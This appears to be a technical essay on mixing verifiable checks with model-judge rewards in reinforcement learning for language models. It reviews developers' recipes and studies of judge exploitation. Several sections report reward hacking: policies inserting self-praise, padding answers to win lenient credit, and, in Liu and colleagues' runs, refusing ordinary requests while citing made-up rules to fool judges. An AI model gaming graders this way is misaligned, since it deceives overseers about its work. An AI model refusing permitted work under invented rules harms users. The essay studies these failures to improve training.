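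If the ratio is a weighting within each reward, the check has little influence. Suppose the judge gives an average of 4, which becomes 20. The reward is then 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the check fails and 20.5 if it passes, a difference of 2.5 points. Raising one of the five judged scores by a single step adds 0.9 points, so three such rises outweigh a failed check. The paper doesn't give a formula, so the ratio may mean something else, such as the proportions of the two kinds of score across the data.

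During training, the Qwen team's policy learned to raise the judge's scores without making the simulation more faithful. It inserted praise into its predictions, such as a line reporting that an operation had succeeded with every field correctly filled in, or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The team responded with three measures. First, checks supply part of the reward, and the judge's biases don't affect that part. Second, the judge's instructions sort content into types and require an exact match where only one output is correct, so praise inserted there earns nothing. Third, a program extracts the prediction from between fixed tags, so the policy's reasoning never reaches the judge.

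The reward comparisons described alongside the anchor claim don't test it, because neither removes the checks while keeping the five-part rubric. They compare the combined reward with two alternatives. When a judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the initial policy was closer to the real output, training converged slowly. When a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, training barely converged. These results support using several separate scores rather than one all-or-nothing verdict, which fits the argument for criteria. The three measures against self-praise were not evaluated separately either, so the anchor may work as described, or the stricter instructions to the judge may account for most of the benefit.

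On a benchmark of 2,170 predictions, the full training process raised the larger model's score from 54.74 to 58.71 and the smaller model's from 47.73 to 56.39. GPT-5.2 scored the predictions on the same five dimensions used in training, with access to the real environment's output. Two other frontier models, also used as judges, ranked the tested models in nearly the same order.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also tests its larger model more independently, by training a separate agent in environments that the model simulates. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one outside benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another, while using a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator produced almost no gain. A simulator that had only learned to praise itself would probably not have helped the agent this much. However, these gains reflect three stages of training, and only the last used the mixed reward.

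Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, uses checks to train the judge itself. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with what Moonshot calls a self-critique rubric reward. On open-ended prompts, the model writes several responses, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, some of which people wrote. On prompts with verifiable rewards, Moonshot uses the checker's results to keep updating the critic during training, according to a summary of *Kimi K2*.

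A critic that keeps changing addresses a weakness of fixed judges, since the policy has less time to learn what it tends to reward. The approach depends on judgement carrying over from one kind of task to another. A critic that has become better at recognising a sound proof may also become better at noticing a contradiction in an essay, but it is less clear why it would become better at noticing that an essay is dull.

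### Relevance, style and design

The case for adding a score is clearest when a useless answer can satisfy a single check. In training for factual accuracy, for example, the reward is the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. The invented scores below illustrate this for three answers to a question about how the railway changed a town's trade.

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Relevance | Mean of all three |
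|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| A full answer with two errors in twenty claims | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| A long, accurate account of the town's church | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

The useful answer ranks last on accuracy alone. Adding a score for detail removes the single sentence's advantage, but the account of the church then ranks first, with a mean of 0.90 against 0.85. The useful answer ranks first only when relevance is scored too. A program can count claims once they have been separated, but a judge has to decide whether they answer the question. The judge doesn't need to make fine distinctions here, because an answer about trade is very different from one about a church.

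A creative writing request can combine requirements that are checkable to different degrees. If a user asks for a well-written story of under 500 words that ends at a railway station, a program can count the words and a judge can confirm the ending, but nobody can reduce good prose to a rule. A model rewarded only for the word limit or only for the prose could neglect the other. Work such as *RLMR*, which Motwani and colleagues cite, applies mixed rewards to creative writing for this reason. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, describes how Moonshot uses programs to give a pass or fail in mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, and a critic to make comparisons against rubrics for creative writing and the reading of a user's intent.

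Web design is the clearest case for putting both scores on the same output, because a page needs to work and to look right. *WebVibe* gives each score half the weight, and its judge compares the page with reference screenshots instead of rating beauty in the abstract. Gunjal and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the screenshots to help, since a reference answer improved their judged reward about as much as a rubric did. However, a well-designed page may lose points for not resembling the reference.

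### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek-R1 is an early example of a well-known model trained on both checked and judged rewards. It combined them in its final training stage, after earlier stages devoted to reasoning and to imitating good responses. The final stage ran for 1,700 steps and used general prompts, along with the reward models that scored the responses to them, only in the last 400.

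DeepSeek-AI said it limited training on the model-based preference reward because longer training could lead to reward hacking. The company thus accepted half of the supporters' case. It found preference scores useful for helpfulness and style, which it had no rules to check, but it didn't trust the rules in the mixture to prevent reward hacking over a full run.

They could hardly have done so directly, because the two rewards scored different prompts. A correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't lower the reward for a flattering answer to a request for advice. Mixing the prompts protects a quality only because the same policy parameters are used for both kinds. Training on mathematics may preserve careful reasoning that also improves advice, and mathematical explanations may benefit from a clearer style learned by training on advice.

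*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides some evidence of such carry-over. In one experiment, the team applied the mixed reward only to terminal sessions. The judged score rose by 14.2 points on terminal sessions and by 5.0 to 11.8 points on software engineering, web search and tool calls, none of which appeared in that stage of training. But all four tasks involve predicting what an environment will return, so they are probably more alike than writing a helpful letter and writing a readable proof.

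### Current recipes

Technical reports from 2026 show that developers now treat judged scores as standard, but most use checked scores for some types of prompt and judged scores for others. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, separates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from reinforcement learning without them. For open-ended prompts, a reward model reasons before comparing each response with a fixed reference response. The reward is the estimated probability that the response beats the reference, derived from the reward model's confidence. For research reports, a judge marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied.

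StepFun also uses model judges for verifiable rewards. In its own comparison over 450 training steps, using a model to judge scientific and mathematical answers gave results 2.0% better on average than using a standard answer-matching program. Such programs often reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format, which may explain the difference. The judge has a narrow job here, which is to compare an answer with a known solution.

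Microsoft AI (2026) describes the recipe for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in more detail. It first trained three specialists, for science and competitive programming, for agentic coding, and for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model to imitate responses from all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. Every specialist's reward had the same form:

reward = task reward + 0.5 × language score − 0.25 × length penalty

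The task reward comes from running code, from a judge or from a reward model, depending on the prompt. The language score starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the model's reasoning, so ten such words lower the total reward by 0.025 and two hundred lower it by the full 0.5. The length penalty is proportional to the response's share of the maximum length multiplied by the fraction of attempts that solve the problem. A response of half the maximum length loses 0.1 on a problem that 80% of attempts solve, but only about 0.01 on one that 10% solve, so the policy can still think at length on hard problems. Microsoft dropped the penalty in the last phase, when it allowed the longest responses.

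On a coding problem, programs compute every term in this reward, so it protects two properties beyond correctness without a judge. Microsoft also had a practical reason for including the language score. Mixed-language reasoning tended to accompany a growing mismatch between the policy being updated and the copy that generated its responses, and that mismatch destabilised training. The score made the reasoning more readable as a by-product.

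Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a safety reward that treats both complying with an unsafe request and refusing a harmless one as defects, weighted by how much harm could result. If the reward counted only unsafe compliance, the model could satisfy it most easily by refusing everything. Penalizing needless refusals protects helpfulness, just as a relevance score protects usefulness in factual answers. Microsoft reports that the model balances safety and helpfulness well, but this is the developer's own assessment.

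Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) similarly describes "Mixed On-policy Reinforcement Learning", which combines diverse reward signals in one training process for a model that handles images and text. Plesner and colleagues note that developers may want to reward style, consistency and length as well as correctness, citing Microsoft's report and Xiaomi's 2026 report on the successor family, MiMo-V2.6. Moonshot has since followed K2 with *Kimi K3* (2026), so K2's self-critique is best read as an influential recipe from 2025.

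Sending each prompt to either a checker or a judge is simple, and it keeps an unreliable judge away from tasks that a program can score. But a mathematical answer may then never get a score for clarity, and a letter may never get one for arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) assigns a scoring method to each criterion instead of each prompt, so a single rubric can contain some criteria that a program verifies and others that a judge scores. All prompts go through the same GRPO loop. Because checked and judged scores apply to the same response, a bakery page with a broken order button loses reward even when the judge gives its layout a high score.

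## The case that the judge becomes the new target

Sceptics of judged rewards accept that a checker will catch the broken order button, but they worry about the layout score. A policy can raise that score by improving the layout or by adding features that the judge wrongly scores as good layout, and training reinforces whichever the policy finds more easily. If it finds those features first, the layout stays as neglected as before, and training may also improve the buttons less.

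### The toy case with a judge

The earlier toy policy divided ten units of effort between correctness, c, and design, s, and its work had a true value of √c + √s. Rewarding correctness alone gave a value of 3.16. Suppose the policy can also spend some of that effort, m, on making the page look well designed without improving its design. The judge estimates the page's design as s + 2m. The composite reward uses this estimate in place of s in the true value, which gives √c + √(s + 2m).

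A unit of effort on m earns twice as much credit as a unit on s, so the policy puts nothing into s. It divides its effort between c and m so that a little more of either would add the same reward. This happens when 1/(2√c) = 1/√(2m), or m = 2c, which gives c = 3.33 and m = 6.67. The reward is then 5.48, compared with 4.47 for five units each of correctness and real design, but the true value is only √3.33 + √0 = 1.83. Adding the judge makes the work worse than rewarding correctness alone, because the policy moves two-thirds of its effort from correctness to m, which does nothing to improve the design.

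The result reverses when effort on appearance (m) earns less reward than the same effort on substance (s), as when the judge credits s + 0.5m. The policy then puts no effort into m, splits its effort evenly between correctness and design, and produces work with a value of 4.47, the highest possible.

| What the reward covers | c | s | m | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
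| Correctness and s + 2m | 3.33 | 0 | 6.67 | 1.83 |
| Correctness and s + 0.5m | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Correctness and s + 2√m | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.22 |
| s + 2m only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The switch is abrupt. Even with a multiplier of 1.01 instead of 2, the true value is only 2.23. The abruptness comes from assuming no diminishing returns to appearance, whereas a page can carry only so many reassuring badges before another adds nothing. In the fourth row, the credit for appearance grows with the square root of m. The policy puts one unit into appearance, after which real design earns more reward, and the true value ends at 4.22. A judge with a few easily exploited weaknesses that soon stop yielding reward is therefore much better than no judge.

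Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a person with a fixed amount of effort to spend and an evaluator who sees only certain measurements of the outcome. If the person can replace one activity with a mix of others that takes less effort, without lowering any measurement, then no scoring rule that rewards higher measurements will induce any of that activity. In the toy case, half a unit of m replaces a whole unit of s, so changing the weights in the reward can't restore effort on design. If no such replacement exists, some weighted sum of the measurements will induce the activity.

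Their classroom example is more encouraging for composite rewards. One unit of effort spent studying raises a student's test and homework scores by two points each, while one unit spent cheating on either raises only that score, by three points. Cheating therefore takes less effort than studying to raise either score alone. But matching one unit of study on both scores takes two-thirds of a unit of cheating on each, or about 1.33 units in total, so a teacher who balances the two scores can get the student to study. By the same logic, a composite reward protects a quality best when real work on it raises both the checked score and the judged one. Clear labels on a web page might do this, since they help a program find the controls and a visitor read the page. The toy case has no such overlap, because real design raises only the judge's score.

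*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that repeated assessment can allow a scoring rule to induce behavior it otherwise couldn't, if people look ahead and keep the improvements they make. This is little help in ordinary GRPO, which scores each response separately, without accounting for later rounds.

Some flaws in a judge are hard for a language model to exploit, mostly because the policy rarely produces the outputs that would exploit them and needs long training to make those outputs common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for a known bias to a judge's score, and the policy failed to exploit the bias in two of eight settings.

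### How much of a rising score is real

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published the most detailed measurement of this problem in May 2026. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. The policy wrote 16 responses per prompt and went through the data five times. In each field, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge, keeping all other settings the same. On medical answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the majority verdict of a reference panel on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong judge on 92.1%.

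A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers during training, but its grades were not part of the reward.

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts per field that it had not trained on, and found the criteria that the training judge credited in that test but not in the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Suppose the judge newly credits a bakery page for giving its opening hours (weight 3), having no overlapping text (4) and explaining collection (3). If the whole panel rejects only the first of these, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one panel member accepted it, the rate would be zero, so the measure tends to understate the problem as the panel judges it.

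| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | weak | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | weak | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science | strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the credit the policy was newly learning to earn was credit that no panel member would have given. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points, so the more capable policies did not exploit the weak judge any less.

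The rate is a share, so it can rise either because the policy finds more errors to exploit or because it runs out of criteria it can really meet. The panel's rubric scores help interpret a rise. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 updates, then slipped to 0.36 by update 450 while the training judge's score kept rising. By the panel's grading, the policy still ended well above its starting point. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that is computed from the policy's own probabilities and needs no panel.

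The clinical conversations in HealthBench gave a similar result with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by update 200 and fell back to 27.7% by update 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

### Ordinary leniency

The errors behind these figures are ordinary. In 36.0% of the wrongly credited criteria, the judge gave credit when only part of a multi-part requirement was met. In another 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated, as if it credited a bakery page with explaining that customers collect their orders when the page only showed a map. In the remaining 29.4%, it matched too loosely, as if it credited the page with giving Sunday opening hours because the page mentioned a loaf sold on Sundays.

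These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Language models wrote and sorted the error descriptions, so the exact percentages depend on how those models interpreted the errors. Still, the stable proportions suggest that the policy probably gained credit by writing more text that nearly met the criteria, which the judge was already lenient about, rather than by finding a special weakness in the judge.

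Longer training against a weak judge can do more damage. *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, describes runs with newer Qwen3 policies, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded their answers to questions outside the training data. For the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by update 600. By then the policy's answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer on science reached the length limit.

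As the paper points out, a constant grader bias can't explain this pattern, because it would shift one curve up or down without making it fall as the other rises. A bias that grew as the answers changed could explain it, but the empty headings and lists make that less likely.

### A better judge with the same rubric

Even an accurate judge still applies the rubric it is given. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare the trained model with the original on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison tied, most of the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

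In the comparison without a rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's completeness score rose by 1.07 points, but its scores for accuracy, relevance, conciseness and overall quality fell, with conciseness falling the most. All three judges separately found the same pattern of gains and losses. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

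These judges had instructions to favour short, accurate answers and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter one with no errors. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer that rubric training had produced, so judges with more neutral instructions might have shown a weaker preference for the original model.

The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the rating scale counts incorrect claims and longer answers make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through training and measured correlations between changes in several properties of the answers. As answers met more of the criteria that ask for particular content, they made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The policy's individual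 statements may therefore have been about as reliable as before, although a patient reading one of its answers would still see more false statements.

### Criteria that reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encouraged this behaviour. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of something, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. The remaining criteria fitted neither group.

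People can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or wander off topic. The bakery rubric puts 8 of its 14 points on things the page should avoid, so it is far more balanced than the rubrics in the study.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for criteria that require safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers as slightly less safe.

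This evidence is correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while answers that met more absence criteria did not. But longer answers contain more of almost everything, so they would tend to meet more presence criteria even if something else had made them longer. A direct test would be to train the same policy on rubrics with rebalanced weights, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to later work.

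They offer one comparison, with HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. When judges rated answers overall without a rubric, the trained model's rating fell by only 0.24 points, and they note that the weaker effects there are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria. However, the policy never trained on those criteria and the judges never saw them, so their balance can't explain why the ratings fell less. A better explanation is that HealthBench asks different kinds of questions, on which the trained model's habits do less harm.

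### How far a better judge helps

The same study is partly reassuring about judged rewards, because quality fell much less under the strong judge than under the weak one. GPT-5.4 alone graded all four runs without rubrics. By its grades, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in science, though, the model trained under the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

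Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once because of computing costs. Their error estimates cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, so a different random seed might change the results. The gap between judges in medicine is large enough that it probably reflects more than chance, especially since the ordering is the same in science. The final 0.31 points in science are less certain.

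The panel may also make the strong judge look worse than it is. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with medical and scientific experts, using a measure of agreement that counts met and unmet criteria equally. In medicine, the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2, and the weak judge 76.3. By this test, the panel was no better than the strong judge at matching human experts, so a doctor might have allowed some of the 15 to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge. However, the experts had labelled answers from GPT-4 models, and agreement on those doesn't guarantee agreement on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of updates to score well with the judge.

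### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural improvement is to have the judge reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge that stood in for the true preference. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges to train three policies on general requests. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning like the gold judge's. Each score was an overall rating from 0 to 9, rather than separate marks for each criterion, and was the only reward.

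In experiments by Liu and colleagues, every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking the reward. Most reached the highest possible score from their training judge while their score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also had the gold judge write a rubric for each request and gave these rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter judge. The rubrics raised that judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy trained with it still hacked the reward.

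The most successful policy trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores without doing the tasks it was given. The reasoning judges had appeared to solve the problem because the gold judge's score rose along with theirs, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 updates. When Liu and colleagues read the policy's outputs, they found that it declined ordinary requests, cited rules it had made up and praised its own response. They found this strategy in more than 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about responses written to win a high score, and rewriting the instructions to target this strategy did not help.

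The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing. With only 8 billion parameters, it placed above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3, two leading models of 2025. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to deceive the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, nearly matching o3 on both.

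These results were strongest for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B. Policies from the two other starting models did less well on Arena-Hard, so the same training won't always produce a trick that transfers. The judges' training also mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained the small judges by reinforcement learning alone, without first teaching them to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the policies fooled their training judges but not the gold judge. Skipping the imitation step reversed the outcome even though it lowered the 4-billion-parameter judges' agreement with the gold judge only from 85.9 to 85.1. Judges trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses.

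The study makes a panel's agreement with the training judge harder to interpret, because the answers may be good or may have fooled both. If a stronger judge rejects what the training judge credited, as happened in Scale AI's weak-judge runs, something has still probably gone wrong. The gold judge here is the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge, yet they found no upward trend in exploitation. This may be because their runs lasted fewer than 500 updates, while the sharp rise in Liu and colleagues' runs came later and with much larger batches. Scoring separate criteria may also have protected the judge, because a refusal can hardly meet a criterion that requires a particular medical fact. Neither study tests which explanation is right.

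### From judged rewards to composite ones

In both studies the judge supplied the whole reward, so applying their results to composite rewards requires some inference. Part of that inference follows directly from GRPO's arithmetic, because when every response in a group passes all the checks, the advantages depend only on the judge, as they did for the four bakery pages with working buttons. If the judge gives cluttered pages higher scores for completeness, it will then push the policy towards clutter as strongly as it would if it were the only reward.

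On the other prompts, the checks can penalize a trick that replaces the checked work but not one that only accompanies it. The refusals that fooled the gold judge replace the work. A policy that declines to build the bakery page fails every button test, so refusing would not raise the total reward if those tests had enough weight. Longer answers, extra headings and added disclaimers can accompany working buttons or a correct number, and the output would still pass the checks.

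Replacing a checker with a judge can let a policy earn reward for wrong answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which a small model was given the true answer and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on the test set peaked early, and the policy began to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also trained policies on GSM8K with a judge, and the answers that fooled the judge were ordinary wrong solutions. A checker would have given those solutions no credit for correctness, but it would not necessarily have prevented the brackets in the first run, because a correct answer can contain them too.

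In the toy case, too, all ten units of effort go into appearance when the flawed judge is used alone, and the work is worth nothing. Keeping the checker as well preserves 3.33 units of correctness but no design. This matches the remedy Alibaba's Qwen team described as an objective anchor, if the anchor protects only the part of the answer that a program can check.

It is less certain how well the pattern of longer, weaker answers carries over to combined training. Training on mathematics or code may keep a policy careful in its prose too, and neither Scale AI's runs nor Liu and colleagues' could show this. But the checks would not prevent the pattern. If a program verified only the dose in the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate while a judge scored the explanation for completeness, the policy could give the right dose, surround it with three times as much text, some of it false, and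 still receive the full reward from the check.

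## Sums, weights and gates as ways to combine the scores

A check on the dose of sodium bicarbonate keeps the dose correct only while getting it right is the policy's most reliable way to earn reward, which depends on how the developer combines the checked score with the others. In a paper from October 2026, Li and colleagues argue that common ways of combining scores can ruin correctness even when every score measures something worthwhile, and that gating prevents this. Their experiments support this argument when the side rewards are easy to earn, but don't test whether any rule protects a quality that only a judge can score.

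### The main rules

Let R_P be the checked score and R_A a side reward, meaning any other score in the mixture. If each score is either 0 or 1, four of the rules give a fixed reward for each combination of scores.

| Rule | Formula | Passes the check only | Earns the side reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | R_P + R_A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 0.9R_P + 0.1R_A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
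| Minimum | min(R_P, R_A) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | R_P(1 + R_A)/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Under the plain sum, a working but ugly bakery page earns as much as an attractive page with dead buttons. The weighted sum scores the working page higher. The minimum gives both pages nothing, so only a page that works and looks good earns any reward. With the gate, the side reward counts only if the page passes the check, but a page that merely works still earns something.

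A Lagrangian constraint sets a target for one score and adjusts that score's weight during training. Li and colleagues adapted the method from Moskovitz and colleagues, using the reward R_P + νR_A. The weight ν grows while fewer than half the responses earn the side reward, R_A, and shrinks once more than half do. A developer worried about correctness would more naturally set the target for R_P, which Li and colleagues didn't try. They also mention mixtures of judges but didn't test one.

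Per-score normalisation changes the advantage instead of the reward. Ordinary GRPO adds the scores, then normalises the totals by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The per-score method normalises each score separately in the same way, then adds the results.

### When a weight stops working

A small weight seems like an easy way to keep a side reward in its place. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard prompt and none passes the check, but one earns the side reward. With a side weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and seven zeros. With a side weight of 0.5, they are 0.5 and seven zeros. The advantages are the same in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. When K of n responses share the higher of two rewards, each of those K has an advantage of

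√((n − K)/K)

which is √7, or about 2.65, for one response in eight. The weight matters only if some response in the group passes. The table below gives the check the rest of the weight, so a pass earns 0.9 or 0.5.

| Group of eight | Side weight | Side reward only | Passes the check only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None passes | 0.1 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| None passes | 0.5 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
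| One passes | 0.1 | −0.08 | +2.63 | −0.42 |
| One passes | 0.5 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

When one response in a group of eight passes the check and the side weight is 0.1, a response that earns only the side reward gets a slightly negative advantage, as the developer intended. But if the policy passes a prompt's check 10% of the time, 43% of its groups contain no pass, and at a pass rate of 2%, 85% contain none. In those groups the policy can learn only from the side reward, and because all prompts train the same parameters, what it learns there can affect its answers to easier prompts.

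The problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, so in a group where no response passes, the response with the side reward would get an advantage of 0.09 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.44 at a weight of 0.5.

### Normalising each score separately

Scores also differ in how much they vary, and the more variable one dominates a plain sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If one score has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 1, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. Normalising each score before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

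One experiment on translation combined a learned score for accuracy with an automatic score for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model translating into Japanese learned to raise its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When each score was normalised separately, it preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

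Adding a language check to ordinary GRPO gave nearly the same benefit as per-score normalisation. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs under ordinary GRPO weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under per-score normalisation. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the figure for ordinary GRPO fell to 1.2%. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the resulting translations beat the original model's 71.5% of the time, against 74.0% with per-score normalisation. Most of the damage therefore came from a readability score that rewarded English text, and a program could detect that text.

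In a third experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a rule that rewards answers close to a reference length. Under ordinary GRPO, the reward model's score rose and the length score fell. With per-score normalisation, both scores barely changed. For one model, the reward model's score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider this the right outcome when two equally important scores conflict, but it also means the policy learned very little from either score.

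*GDPO* (2026) describes a similar method that also rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger. It argues for normalising the scores separately because adding them first loses information, a problem that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls reward collapse. Suppose that, of eight responses, one only passes the check, six only earn the side reward and one does neither. Under the plain sum, the first seven all have an advantage of +0.38. Normalising separately gives the passing response +0.91 and the six that earn the side reward +0.20 each, because passing is rarer in this group. In a test on using software tools, the correctness score kept improving throughout training with *GDPO*'s method.

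But the six responses with only the side reward add up to +1.20, more than the +0.91 for the one that passes, so the update still favours the more common behaviour. Separate normalisation can also undo a protective weight. If, in a group of eight, one response only passes and another only earns the side reward, each gets +2.27, even if the developer had multiplied the side reward by 0.1 before normalisation.

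Applying the weights after normalisation avoids this. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the side-reward response gets −0.08 in that group, and in a group where nothing passes it gets +0.26 instead of +2.65. Ichihara and colleagues suggest this extension for cases where one score matters more or is more reliable than another, as is usual with a checker and a judge, but they left it to future work. Li and colleagues tested only the equally weighted version.

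### A policy with two habits

Li and colleagues explain why a policy can lose correctness during training by modeling one that chooses among three habits. For the bakery page, these are decorating, building and doing nothing useful. Decorating always earns the side reward for appearance and passes the button tests with probability η. Building earns the side reward with probability η and passes the tests with probability η + (1 − η)ρ. Here η is the probability that one page satisfies both scores, and ρ is the probability that building passes the tests in the remaining cases.

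If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, a policy that always builds passes the tests 91% of the time and earns the side reward 10% of the time. Its average reward under the plain sum is 1.01. A policy that always decorates earns the side reward every time and passes 10% of the time, for an average of 1.10.

Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO ends up with a policy that always decorates, whatever policy it starts from. The result covers every rule that treats the two scores alike, rewards success on either one alone, and never lowers the reward when a score rises. In a simulation with the values above, the initial policy built nine times as often as it decorated. Training first made it build even more often, then switched it to decorating. If people value correctness at 0.9 and appearance at 0.1, a policy that always decorates is worth 0.19, while one that always builds is worth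 0.83.

The proof applies to the average update, without sampling noise, and gives no limit on how long the change can take. In one case that Li and colleagues calculated, the change took about a million updates, far more than in a normal training run.

Part of the theorem is unsurprising, since the plain sum rewards decorating more than building. For an algorithm that maximises expected reward, the fix would be to set the side reward's weight below ρ times the check's weight. Li and colleagues' calculations show that this fails for GRPO on hard prompts. When no page can satisfy both scores and ρ is 0.2 or less, GRPO ends up decorating at every side weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the check's weight, even when it starts out building 85% of the time. When ρ is 0.75 or more, any side weight below the check's is low enough to prevent this. A developer who trains on a mixture of easy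 and hard prompts therefore can't count on one weight being safe for all of them.

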